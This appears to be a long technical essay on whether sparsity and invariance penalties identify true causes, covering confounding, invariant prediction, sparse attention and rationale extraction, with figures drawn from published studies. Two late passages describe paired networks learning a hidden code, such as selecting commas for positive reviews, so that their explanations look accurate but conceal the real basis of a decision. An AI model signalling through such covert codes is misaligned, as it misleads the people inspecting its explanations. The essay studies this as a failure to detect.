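### When the correlate is cheaper than the causes

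A better search does not help if the spurious feature fits the data as well as the causes do. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the rainfall in two valleys, and y = x₁ + x₂ is the height of the river they feed, with every variable measured as a deviation from its average. A gauge in the river reads s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, scaled to have the same variance as each cause.

The two causes predict y perfectly with weights of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The gauge also predicts y perfectly, with a single weight of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Any mixture of the two solutions has a larger L1 penalty than the gauge alone. The L0 penalty is also smaller for the gauge, because it is one feature instead of two. But moving the gauge's needle does not raise the river, and if someone recalibrates the gauge, the sparse model fails while the model based on rainfall still works.

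The same arithmetic applies to a model that can represent a red ball with one unit for "red" and one for "ball", or with a single unit for "red ball". If every unit has the same length, and the unit for the pair points halfway between the other two, the penalty is 2 for the separate units and 1.41 for the single unit. A penalty on each description therefore favours memorised pairs.

A penalty on a whole table of links can have the opposite effect. In the instruction-following agent's world, nine links join the colour and type words to the nine attributes. If each of the 18 colour–type pairs had its own unit instead, each unit would need links from two words, making 36 links. So the sparsest solution can consist of parts or pairs, depending on what the penalty counts. This also affects methods that must find unlabelled concepts.

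### Can shrinkage undo a hidden common cause?

In the examples so far, the spurious feature adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the causes, but many spurious features do improve such a prediction. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give the example of telling cows from camels by body shape, background colour and the time of the photograph. The time is useless, and including it adds a little noise to the estimates. But cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background helps whenever the shape is unclear. A sparse model is therefore likely to keep the background, and more pictures of the same kind only strengthen the evidence that it is useful.

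Features of this kind often arise from a hidden common cause, or confounder, which affects both the features and the outcome. The strongest theoretical argument that penalties can help comes from Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*. Suppose

Y = Xa + E,

where a holds the true causal effects and E is everything else that influences Y. If a hidden cause makes E correlate with X, ordinary regression finds a plus an error term, Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XE. Here Σ_XX contains the covariances among the features, and Σ_XE their covariances with E. This error remains even with unlimited data.

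Overfitting produces an error of the same form as confounding. In a small sample, features correlate with the noise by chance even without a confounder, and the regression coefficients reflect these correlations as well as the real effects. Penalties reduce the error in the same way whether it comes from overfitting or confounding. Janzing made the analogy exact by modelling the confounder as many independent hidden sources, which correspond to the individual samples in overfitting. If there are as many sources as samples, and the influences follow matching distributions, the two errors have the same distribution.

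The argument assumes that the hidden sources affect the outcome in a random direction, with no tendency to strengthen or oppose the true effects. For example, a single feature's true effect and confounding error might both come from normal distributions around zero with the same spread. Regression estimates only their sum, and the best estimate of the true effect is half of that sum. If the effect and the error are both 1, regression gives 2, and halving it gives the right answer. If the error is instead −0.5, regression gives 0.5, and halving it makes the estimate worse, but halving helps on average over many such cases. More generally, the ideal strength of the squared penalty in ridge regression, under this model, is the variance of the confounding divided by the variance of the true effects.

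Choosing that strength is difficult. The usual method, cross-validation, fits the model with several values of λ on part of the data and keeps the value whose fit best predicts the rest. But the confounder affects both parts alike, so a model that relies on it predicts the held-out part well. With plenty of data, cross-validation therefore selects a penalty close to zero. Correcting this would require data from a different distribution.

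Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding from the regression weights. In this model, confounding tends to concentrate the weights in directions where the features vary little. The method then raises λ until the weights shrink to the estimated size of the true effects.

In simulations with 30 features and 1,000 samples, an attempt counted as a success if its error was clearly lower than that of both ordinary regression and a model with all weights set to zero. It counted as a failure if its error was clearly higher than that of at least one of them.

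| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding estimate, ridge | 69% | 8% |
| Confounding estimate, lasso | 55% | 13% |
| Cross-validation, ridge | 8% | 56% |
| Cross-validation, lasso | 15% | 54% |

Janzing also tried the method on measurements of red wine. Alcohol content strongly influences the taste ratings and correlates with other ingredients, so leaving it out of the data makes it a hidden confounder. The relative error of the remaining weights was about 0.8 without correction, 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with the lasso.

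This supports shrinkage more than sparsity. Ridge regression, which sets no weights to zero, did better than the lasso in the simulations, where the true effects were not sparse. But shrinkage does not separate spurious weights from true ones. With uncorrelated features of equal variance, both penalties act on each weight as in the earlier single-link example, so a large spurious weight can survive shrinkage that removes or nearly removes a small true one.

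Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions, and warns that it does not justify blindly using strong penalties to infer causes. Janzing wrote the paper to start a discussion about whether causal models need stronger penalties than predictive ones.

Chennuru Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, settled that question for ridge regression in a linear model with many features. If the true effects and the confounding are independent, in the sense that their directions are unrelated, causal learning always needs a stronger penalty than prediction does. Without this assumption, anything can happen. The single feature again illustrates the possibilities, each with a true effect of 1:

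| Confounding error | Regression finds | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | shrink by half |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | enlarge |
| −3 | −2 | shrink to zero |

In the last case, the data lead a model in the wrong direction, so a model that learned nothing would be closer to the truth. Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues describe learning from such data as actively harmful. The observed data alone cannot show which case applies, because models with and without a hidden cause can produce exactly the same distribution.

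### When the penalty causes the confounding

Janzing's argument concerns a common cause that is missing from the data. Even when the data include the common cause, a penalty can bring back the confounding that including it was meant to remove. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016) call this regularisation-induced confounding in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*. They wanted to estimate a treatment's effect on an outcome while controlling for many other variables. With so many controls, it seemed natural to shrink their weights and leave the treatment's weight alone.

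Suppose the treatment and one control each have a true effect of 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.7. If the penalty removes the control entirely, the treatment's estimated effect will include the part of the control's effect that the treatment predicts, so it becomes 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17. A treatment with no true effect would get an estimate of 0.07, because it correlates with a true cause that the penalty removed.

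Hahn and colleagues simulated this case 1,000 times, with 1,000 samples each time. They included 50 further controls that were uncorrelated with the treatment, and only one of these affected the outcome. Ordinary regression overestimated the treatment effect by 0.001 on average, while the penalised version overestimated it by 0.048, almost half the true effect. The penalised version's 95% intervals were less than half as wide as those of ordinary regression, which made its estimates look more precise, but they contained the true value only 35% of the time.

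Unequal penalties explain this example, but the sparsest fit can still pick a correlate when all the variables are treated equally. Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, simulated doctors who prescribe a heart drug according to the difference between two blood pressure readings. Their model was a sum of decision trees with a built-in preference for small trees. It needs many splits on blood pressure to represent the patients' risk, but a single split on the drug represents it nearly as well, because patients at high risk usually receive the drug. The model therefore uses the drug as a shortcut, like the river gauge, and misstates the drug's effect.

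Their remedy is to estimate each patient's chance of receiving the drug and add that estimate to the inputs. The model can then represent the risk through this estimate with as small a penalty as through the drug. This reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.14, for a true effect of 1. The remedy requires knowing which feature is the treatment, but in a table of word–concept links, any entry could be the treatment.

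A sparse fit is most likely to drop causes that have weak effects. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) studies variables that strongly predict who receives a treatment but only weakly affect the outcome. Because their effect on the outcome is weak, a strong penalty can remove them from the model, which biases the estimated effect of the treatment even if the model is otherwise correct.

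Shrinkage can therefore reduce the effect of an unmeasured common cause, but it can also restore the effect of a measured one. A language model's inputs are likely to include some common causes and lack others. For example, a text may contain information about its topic but not about how it was selected for the training data.

### Features that always occur together

If two features are identical throughout the training data, a sparsity penalty can't determine which one is the cause. Suppose every ball is blue and nothing else is, and the weights on "is a ball" and "is blue" must sum to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as 0 and 1, or 0.3 and 0.7, and the L1 penalty is 1 in every case. An L0 penalty is lower when only one feature has weight, but it is the same whichever feature that is. A squared penalty gives each feature half the weight.

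Meinshausen and Yu point out that if two equally sparse sets of weights produce the same predictions on the data, we cannot tell them apart. The swapped links in the room of keys and balls were an example. A designer could make the penalty favour shape over colour by penalising colour more heavily, but then the answer would come from the designer's knowledge and not from sparsity.

An intervention separates the two features. Painting a blue ball red doesn't change the right answer to "go to the ball", but a model that relies on blue will get it wrong. When experiments are impossible, data from several environments may be enough if the correlation differs between them, such as when 95% of balls are blue in one collection of rooms and 70% in another.

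Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a method on this idea. If the outcome responds to its causes in the same way in every environment, a model that uses exactly those causes predicts equally well in all of them, however else the environments differ. Predictions that rely on a correlate usually get worse in some environments. The method tests sets of features and keeps the sets that predict equally well in every environment. With high probability, the set of true causes is one of these, so the method reports only the features that all the remaining sets share. There may be none if the environments differ too little.

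### Adding sparsity to invariance

A sparse variant comes from Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*. Their method adds up the prediction errors from all environments, then adds a penalty on instability:

Σₑ E[(y − βᵀx)²] + γ Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} Σₑ (E[(y − βᵀx)xⱼ])².

In this formula, e runs over the environments, E is the average within one environment, and j runs over the features. The factor 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} is 1 if the model uses feature j and 0 otherwise. For each feature in use, the penalty measures how strongly the remaining error correlates with that feature in each environment. A cause with the right weight leaves no such correlation in any environment. The weight of a spurious feature is typically too low in one environment and too high in another. If there are many candidate features, Fan and colleagues also add an ordinary L0 penalty.

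The cows and camels show how this works. As in an example from Gu and colleagues, suppose that 95% of the animals stand on their usual background in one set of pictures and 70% in the other. Suppose also that body shape alone identifies 80% of the animals in both sets, that the two clues fail independently, and that cows and camels are equally common. Coding every variable as +1 or −1 gives these values for the formula above:

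| Features in the model | No instability penalty (γ = 0) | With instability penalty (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Background only | 1.16 | 1.91 |
| Shape and background | 0.87 | 1.34 |

Without the instability penalty, the best model uses both features. If sparsity then limits the model to one feature, the model keeps the background, because the background predicts correctly 82.5% of the time on average and the shape only 80%. With the instability penalty, the best model uses the shape alone. This model is also sparse, but only because the penalty removed the unstable feature, the background.

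Dropping the background makes the model less accurate on new pictures that resemble the old ones. It helps only when the correlation between animal and background disappears or reverses, for example on a farm where cows and camels share the same field.

Fan and colleagues proved that their method finds the causal weights, given enough data and a large enough γ. The result holds if every set of features that includes a correlate of the remaining error has different best weights in at least two environments. Having two environments does not guarantee this. Gu and colleagues give an example in which x₁ causes y, and y causes x₂. In one environment x₂ is half of y plus noise, and in the other it is twice y plus noise. The best weight for predicting y from x₂ is 0.4 in both, so x₂ looks as stable as the true cause. Predicting y from x₂ also gives the same average error as predicting it from x₁.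 A third environment, with x₂ equal to y plus noise, would give a weight of 0.5 and show that the weight on x₂ is not stable.

Finding a stable set of features is also computationally hard. Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Sparse regression also involves a hard search problem, but the L1 penalty offers a fast substitute that still predicts well. Gu and colleagues show that no equally general substitute can exist for invariance, and conclude that finding invariant features is fundamentally harder than finding sparse ones. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) constructs related cases in which the environments expose the spurious feature, but the few features that truly predict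 the outcome remain hard to find.

Gu and colleagues' method uses an L1 penalty whose weight on each feature depends on how much predictions can vary between environments when the model includes that feature. Raising the overall strength of the penalty gradually moves the solution from the most predictive model to the causal one. To limit computation, the method examines only small groups of features at a time, so it finds the causal solution only if the relations among the features are simple enough.

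### Invariance in neural networks

The same idea exists for neural networks, which have to learn their features as well as choose among them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to produce features for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* that this fails when a model has more features than training examples. Such a model can fit all its examples perfectly by using every feature, including spurious and random ones. Its error is then zero in every environment, so no other classifier could do better, and the model passes the test for invariance despite using spurious features.

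Zhou and colleagues limit the number of active parts of the network from the start of training. The spurious and random features greatly outnumber the stable ones, so a small network cannot hold enough of them to fit the training data and has to use the stable features to reach a low error. Pruning after training would be too late, because the full network may already have ignored the stable features, and pruning would then remove them for good. Zhou and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 29% over earlier methods.

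Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found errors in the mathematical analysis behind this method, which had confused sample averages with population averages. They proved a corrected result for a linear model, showing that combining invariance with an L0 limit equal to the number of stable features selects exactly those features. The amount of data the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so thousands of irrelevant features increase it only slightly. They also replaced the search through all subsets with a faster procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights and sets all but the largest to zero.

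Du and Banerjee apply the limit to the features that enter the network's last layer. Zhou and colleagues remove connections inside the network, but the last layer can still use every feature the network produces. A network with few connections may therefore still base its answer on many features.

All these methods need training environments in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), if the environments are very similar and a spurious feature gives a low error, that feature may count as stable under the usual IRM penalty. Ordinary text has no labels for such environments, so *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, had to create them by building training sets that differed in the strength of the spurious correlation. This requires knowing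 in advance which correlation is spurious.

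## Does attending to fewer words show what a decision rests on?

An L1 penalty on a table of links selects features once for the whole data set, because a feature with zero weight is left out of every prediction. In text, the words that matter change from one sentence to the next, so a model has to select them for each sentence, as sparse attention does. The few words that keep a non-zero weight are a short explanation of the model's decision only if the decision depended on them.

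### From softmax to sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed the best-known replacement for softmax. Their function, sparsemax, takes a list of scores z and returns the closest possible list of weights p:

sparsemax(z) = argmin ‖p − z‖², where every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1.

The lists of weights that meet these two conditions make up the probability simplex. For three words, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one word, and each edge gives one word a weight of zero. If the scores lie outside the triangle, the nearest point in the triangle is often on an edge or at a corner, so some words get zero weight.

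Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with τ set so that the weights add up to 1. In the earlier example, the L1 penalty did the same to a single link, but the designer chose the threshold.

Suppose "red" scores 1.2, "ball" 0.8 and "the" 0. With a threshold of 0.5, sparsemax gives them weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax gives 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15.

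Sparsemax can also drop a word that matters. If one score is at least 1 higher than all the others, that word gets all the weight. In the first example of attention, "red" scored 2 and "ball" scored 1, so sparsemax would ignore "ball" and the agent could not tell a red ball from a red key. A model that trains with sparsemax can learn to keep such scores closer together. But once a word's score is well below the threshold, a small change in it has no effect on the weights, so training on that example does not push the score back up.

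Two later functions make the degree of sparsity adjustable. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced entmax, which has the form

pᵢ = [(α − 1)zᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1)),

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax, and at α = 2 it is sparsemax. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, proposed sparsegen. In its simplest form, it divides all the scores by 1 − λ and then applies sparsemax. Values of λ close to 1 spread the scores apart and leave few words, while large negative values make the weights nearly equal. For the three words above, the results are:

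| Function | "red" | "ball" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

An entropy penalty adds a multiple of the entropy of the weights, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, to the training loss while keeping softmax. Entropy is largest when all the weights are equal and zero when one word has all the weight. In the table it is 1.00 for softmax and 0.61 for sparsemax. The penalty encourages concentrated weights, but softmax still never produces an exact zero.

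Sparse attention loses little accuracy compared with softmax. Martins and Astudillo tested it on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 82.2% with sparsemax, 82.1% with softmax and 81.0% without attention. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) describes translation models that learn a separate α for each attention head, one of several parallel attention units. These models translated at least as well as softmax models but trained at 75% of the speed. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) applied entmax to long inputs, and other researchers have trained on–off gates for attention in existing language models.

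Martins and Astudillo also showed which words their model selected. In one pair of sentences, the first described a girl in a pink coat with a yellow toy golf club, and the second described a girl in a blue jacket. The model correctly answered "contradiction" and gave weight to "a pink coat", but also to "yellow", which describes the golf club. The selection is short and mostly sensible, but a few such examples cannot show whether the model would have answered differently without those words.

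### Does attention match the influence of words?

Researchers already disagreed about whether ordinary attention explains a model's decisions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention weights often do not correlate with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce the same output. The guide recommends using attention maps as a source of hypotheses rather than as faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that a weak correlation doesn't settle the question, because the other measures may be wrong too.

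*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sparsity improves the match. It used two sets of texts labelled as positive or negative, IMDb and SST, and one labelled by topic, 20News. The models were a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions, and a small two-layer Transformer. Both turn each word into an internal state, a vector that depends on the word and its context, and the final attention step works on these states rather than on the words themselves.

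They measured the importance of each word in two ways. The gradient measure is the size of the change in the output when the word's embedding changes slightly. The leave-one-out measure is the size of the change when the word is missing. They applied the same measures to the internal states. Then they compared each ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With the gradient measure, the results were:

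| Model and data | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | States, softmax | States, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

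Sparse attention therefore usually shows which internal states matter, but not which words do. Some of the near-perfect match for the BiLSTM is automatic, because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the output and so also has zero importance. Even for states, the match depends on how importance is measured. With leave-one-out, the Transformer's correlation on IMDb rose only from 0.10 to 0.19.

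Each state corresponds poorly to a single word because it mixes information from many words. In "this is not a good film", the state at "film" may already contain the effect of "not". A weight of 1 on that state would point to "film", although the decision depends on "not" and "good".

Meister and colleagues measured this mixing with a score that is 0 if a single word determines a state and 1 if all the words influence it equally. For the BiLSTM on IMDb, the score was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. The lowest score in any test was 0.46. Selecting fewer states does little to reduce the number of words that influence each one.

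A model can also move information between states to suit its attention weights. When Meister and colleagues forced very different weights on a trained BiLSTM without changing the rest of it, its accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained a new model to use different weights from the start, its accuracy was 90%, presumably because it had learned to store the useful information in other states.

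One of their conclusions conflicts with their own numbers. They state that the influence of the words becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser, citing negative correlations, from −0.41 to −0.94, between sparsegen's λ and the spread of influence. But they define a larger λ as sparser, so a negative correlation means that influence becomes more concentrated. Either the sign or the conclusion must be wrong, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which. A sentence in Laha and colleagues' paper may have contributed to the confusion, because it gives the limits for λ the wrong way round, contradicting that paper's own formula.

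This problem does not affect the comparison between softmax and sparsemax, which does not involve λ. Across the two models, three data sets and two measures, sparsemax lowered the match with words in seven cases and raised it in five. This supports Meister and colleagues' main conclusion that there is no good reason to assume sparse attention is more interpretable. It gives less support to their suggestion that sparsity makes attention less interpretable.

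### Can a reader recover the decision from the selected words?

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, tested something else and reached a more favourable conclusion. They treated an explanation as a message. An explainer picks a few words from a text and sends them to a "layperson", who has to guess the original classifier's decision. The layperson was usually a simple program that sees the words without their order. The success rate is the share of texts for which the layperson's guess matches the classifier's decision, whether or not that decision was correct.

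| How the explainer picks words | IMDb, 10 words | AG News, 10 words | Yelp, 10 words | SNLI, 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 92.4% | 58.3% | 75.8% |
| Gradient | 86.3% | 96.5% | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Softmax attention | 93.1% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| Sparsemax attention | 93.3% | 95.9% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

Softmax attention did better than gradients on every data set, and sparsemax attention did better than gradients on all but AG News. The evidence for sparsity is weaker, because although sparsemax had a higher success rate than softmax on three of the four data sets, its row comes from a different classifier than the others. Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only for the same classifier. One classifier's decisions may be easier to guess than another's. Random words also did well on AG News, where almost any ten words from an article reveal its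 topic.

The researchers then replaced the program with people, who saw the selected words as a jumbled cloud. For 200 film reviews, people guessed the classifier's decision from five words. They were right 89.3% of the time when softmax attention selected the words, 89.0% with sparsemax, and 73.5% with gradient. Sparsemax can also set the number of words automatically. When it did, it sent about 13 per review, and people guessed correctly 87.8% of the time. A main advantage of sparse attention is thus that nobody has to choose the number of words in advance.

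These results are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues. A word can indicate a decision without having caused it, just as the river gauge showed the river's height. If a model attends to the state at "excellent", a reader can probably infer from that word that the verdict is positive, even if the model also used ten other words.

An explainer and a layperson can also succeed at this game by using a hidden code. Treviso and Martins trained one explainer together with its layperson, so the two could have agreed that "the" means positive and "of" means negative. To prevent this, they banned very common words from the messages and usually hid the classifier's decision from the explainer. With fewer than three words per review, people correctly guessed 96.8% of the decisions on IMDb. On SNLI, people guessed only 58.0% correctly, while the program trained with the explainer guessed 93.5%.

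### What happens when the right place to look is known?

In ordinary text, nobody knows for certain which words a model should use. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) avoids this problem with a task in which the relevant part of the input is known. Each input is a mosaic of nine small images. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight come from seven other categories, such as cats and ships. The model has to say which of the three is present, but it is never told during training which of the nine images to use.

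In Pandey and colleagues' model, a focus network scores each image separately, and the scores become attention weights. A classification network then receives only the weighted average and assigns a label. Pandey and colleagues counted how often the right image received the highest score. They also ran the experiment on synthetic data, with points in a plane instead of images. In both cases, they compared averaging the raw inputs with averaging features from the focus network's last hidden layer.

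The comparison included two further kinds of attention. Spherical softmax divides the square of each score by the sum of all the squares. Hard attention uses only the image with the highest score when it makes a prediction. The model focused correctly in the following shares of cases:

| Attention | Mosaics, raw images | Mosaics, features | Synthetic, raw points | Synthetic, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
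| Softmax | 79.8% | 86.2% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 80.0% | 83.6% | 77.3% | 87.9% |
| Sparsemax | 91.4% | 85.5% | 77.1% | 87.2% |
| Spherical softmax | 91.1% | 91.3% | 71.8% | 89.1% |
| Hard attention | 87.6% | 86.5% | 12.1% | 10.6% |

Sparsemax raised correct focus by almost 12 percentage points when the model averaged raw images, without reducing its accuracy of about 95%. But the advantage disappeared when the model averaged features, which is closer to how language models use attention. It did not appear on the synthetic data.

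The degree of sparsity also does not explain which methods did well. On raw images, the entropy penalty reduced the average number of images with a weight above 0.01 from 4.2 to 3.5, but the model focused no better. With features, spherical softmax spread its weight over as many images as softmax did (about 4.7) but focused correctly more often.

On synthetic data, hard attention was reported to choose the foreground point in only 12% of cases, about what random choice among nine points would achieve, yet to reach 97.3% accuracy. If the model sees only the point it chooses, it has to guess among three classes in the 88% of cases where that point is background. Even if it is always right in the other 12%, its accuracy should be only about 41%. The two figures cannot both be correct for the method as Pandey and colleagues describe it, so the 12% is weak evidence about hard attention.

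Another of their experiments shows more clearly how a model can be accurate while focusing on the wrong point. They trained a small model on three classes and a background, again with nine points per input. For classes 1 and 3, the focus network scored the right point above the background. For class 2, it usually put the weight on a background point. The classification network adapted by predicting class 2 whenever it received something that looked like background. The model classified every input correctly but focused on the right point in only about 67% of cases.

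In the mosaics, such a model checks for cars and birds. If it finds neither, it attends to a cat and outputs "plane". Someone who looked at the attention weights would conclude that the cat led to this output, when the real reason was the absence of cars and birds. Making the attention sparser need not help, because the model could put a weight of exactly 1 on the cat and still be right every time.

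Sparsity should help more with another error that Pandey and colleagues found. If the classification network is powerful enough, it can recognise the class from an even blend of all nine points, so the focus network doesn't have to learn which point to focus on. Sparse attention makes such a blend harder to produce. Pandey and colleagues expected sparsity to help because, in their preliminary experiments, when an accurate model focused on the wrong place, its attention was usually spread out.

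### Making a model decide from a few words

If internal states mix information from the whole text, one solution is to hide most of the text before those states form. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) does this with two networks. A generator reads the whole text and selects some words, and an encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words are the rationale, which *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) defines as a short, simple extract that leads to the same prediction as the full input.

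Nobody tells the generator which words to select. The two networks train together to minimise

‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where enc(z, x) is the prediction from the selected words and y is the correct rating. The number zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 otherwise. The first term measures the error and the second counts the selected words, so it is an L0 penalty on the input. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words. In the middle of a text, a phrase of four words costs 4λ₁ + 2λ₂, while four scattered words cost 4λ₁ + 8λ₂. The penalties therefore favour a few short phrases.

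Each word is either in or out, so the loss does not change smoothly and ordinary gradients can't be used. Lei and colleagues instead draw several random selections from the generator and make those with a low loss more likely. This works, but Treviso and Martins regard sparse attention as a simpler alternative because it trains with ordinary gradients.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on about 1.5 million beer reviews, with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression. For about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence was about. The table shows how many of the selected words came from a sentence about the right aspect. The methods selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects.

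| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-style attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator and encoder | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The good results depended on the choice of training data. People who like how a beer smells usually like how it tastes, and the ratings of two aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse the model, so for each aspect they predicted the rating from the other four and kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews where the prediction was worst. In these reviews, a beer might smell wonderful and look terrible, so only the sentence about smell reliably indicated the smell rating.

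### Why the rationale can be the wrong sentence

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, examined what happens without this filtering. The generator and encoder are trained to find the short extract that best predicts the rating. If the sentence about palate predicts the smell rating as well as the sentence about smell does, the training objective does not favour the right one. Making the rationale shorter does not help, because both sentences may be equally short.

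They illustrate this with variables that are either 0 or 1. Suppose X₁ is what the reviewer writes about smell, Y is the smell rating, and X₂ is the overall comment at the end. Y agrees with X₁ 90% of the time, and X₂ agrees with Y 90% of the time. If good and bad smells are equally common, X₁ and X₂ each predict Y with 90% accuracy.

Suppose that in a second group of reviews 60% of the beers smell good. The description of the smell still predicts the rating with 90% accuracy, whether the smell is good or bad. But a positive overall comment now predicts the rating correctly 92.6% of the time, and a negative one only 86.7%. This change with the mix of beers shows that the overall comment is only a correlate of the rating. The test applies the invariance idea from the previous section to a choice of words.

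To use it, Chang and colleagues add a third network. It makes the same prediction from the same rationale, but also receives the review's group as input. If the rationale contains the true cause, this extra input should not improve the prediction. Whenever the third network predicts better than the second, training penalizes the generator, which pushes it to select other words.

Researchers added a comma or a full stop to IMDb film reviews as a false clue. The punctuation matched the review's verdict in 90% of cases in one training group and 70% in the other, but in 10% and 30% of cases in the test data. The ordinary method included the added punctuation in 78.2% of its test rationales and was 72.3% accurate. The invariant method never selected it and was 87.1% accurate.

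Real correlations were harder to remove. The researchers trained on beer reviews in which the aspects were strongly correlated, and made each method select 20 words. They then measured the share of selected words that came from the right sentences:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 13.5% | 34.3% | 19.8% |
| Invariant selection | 58.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |

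Both methods selected equally few words, so the improvement comes from the groups and not from sparsity. Even so, more than half of the words selected for aroma and palate came from the wrong sentences. Such errors are hard to detect from prediction accuracy. For appearance, accuracy was 77.7% with ordinary selection and 81.3% with the invariant method, although the invariant method chose the right words four times as often.

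The remedy also requires suitable groups. Chang and colleagues formed them by checking how well the ratings of other aspects predicted the target rating, so they needed data that included those ratings. They did not need to know which words were misleading. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) later applied the method to detecting toxic language.

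Chang and colleagues point out that a rationale can be faithful and still contain the wrong words. If a model judges the smell of a beer by the sentence about palate, a rationale containing that sentence correctly reflects the model's behaviour. It identifies a feature that plays a causal role in the model but not in the world.

### A code between the two networks

According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), the two-network design can produce false clues of its own, because the generator can create a correlation between the selected words and the label even if the original data contain none. Suppose every review contains both commas and full stops, so the presence of either is unrelated to the verdict. The generator reads the whole review and could select a comma if the review is positive and a full stop if it is negative. The encoder would then learn to associate commas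 with praise. Its predictions would be accurate and its rationales as short as possible, but the rationales would not show what made a review positive or negative.

This is the same kind of hidden code that Treviso and Martins tried to prevent in their game. It also limits what hiding the rest of the text can achieve, because the encoder decides from the selected words alone, but the generator's choice of those words may depend on any word in the text. The 2025 method attacks the encoder to find such correlations, then trains it not to rely on them. In tests on six text data sets and two graph data sets, the method clearly outperformed other recent rationale methods. Its results were similar to or better than those of Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model.

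Researchers now usually test rationales by ablation. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two widely used measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is left. If a model is 90% confident with the full text, 40% without the rationale and 85% with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 50 points and sufficiency is 5. A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

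The two measures test the words' causal role in the model, which attention weights do not. But they cannot detect the punctuation code, because a comma that makes the encoder output "positive" counts as fully sufficient. The palate sentence would also score well on them if the model relied on it to judge smell.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) explains models after training. It seeks rationales that are both faithful, meaning that they account for the prediction, and similar to those that people would choose. The second aim can work against the first when a model has learned a spurious feature, because a faithful rationale should then look strange to a person.

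### Explanations that models write themselves

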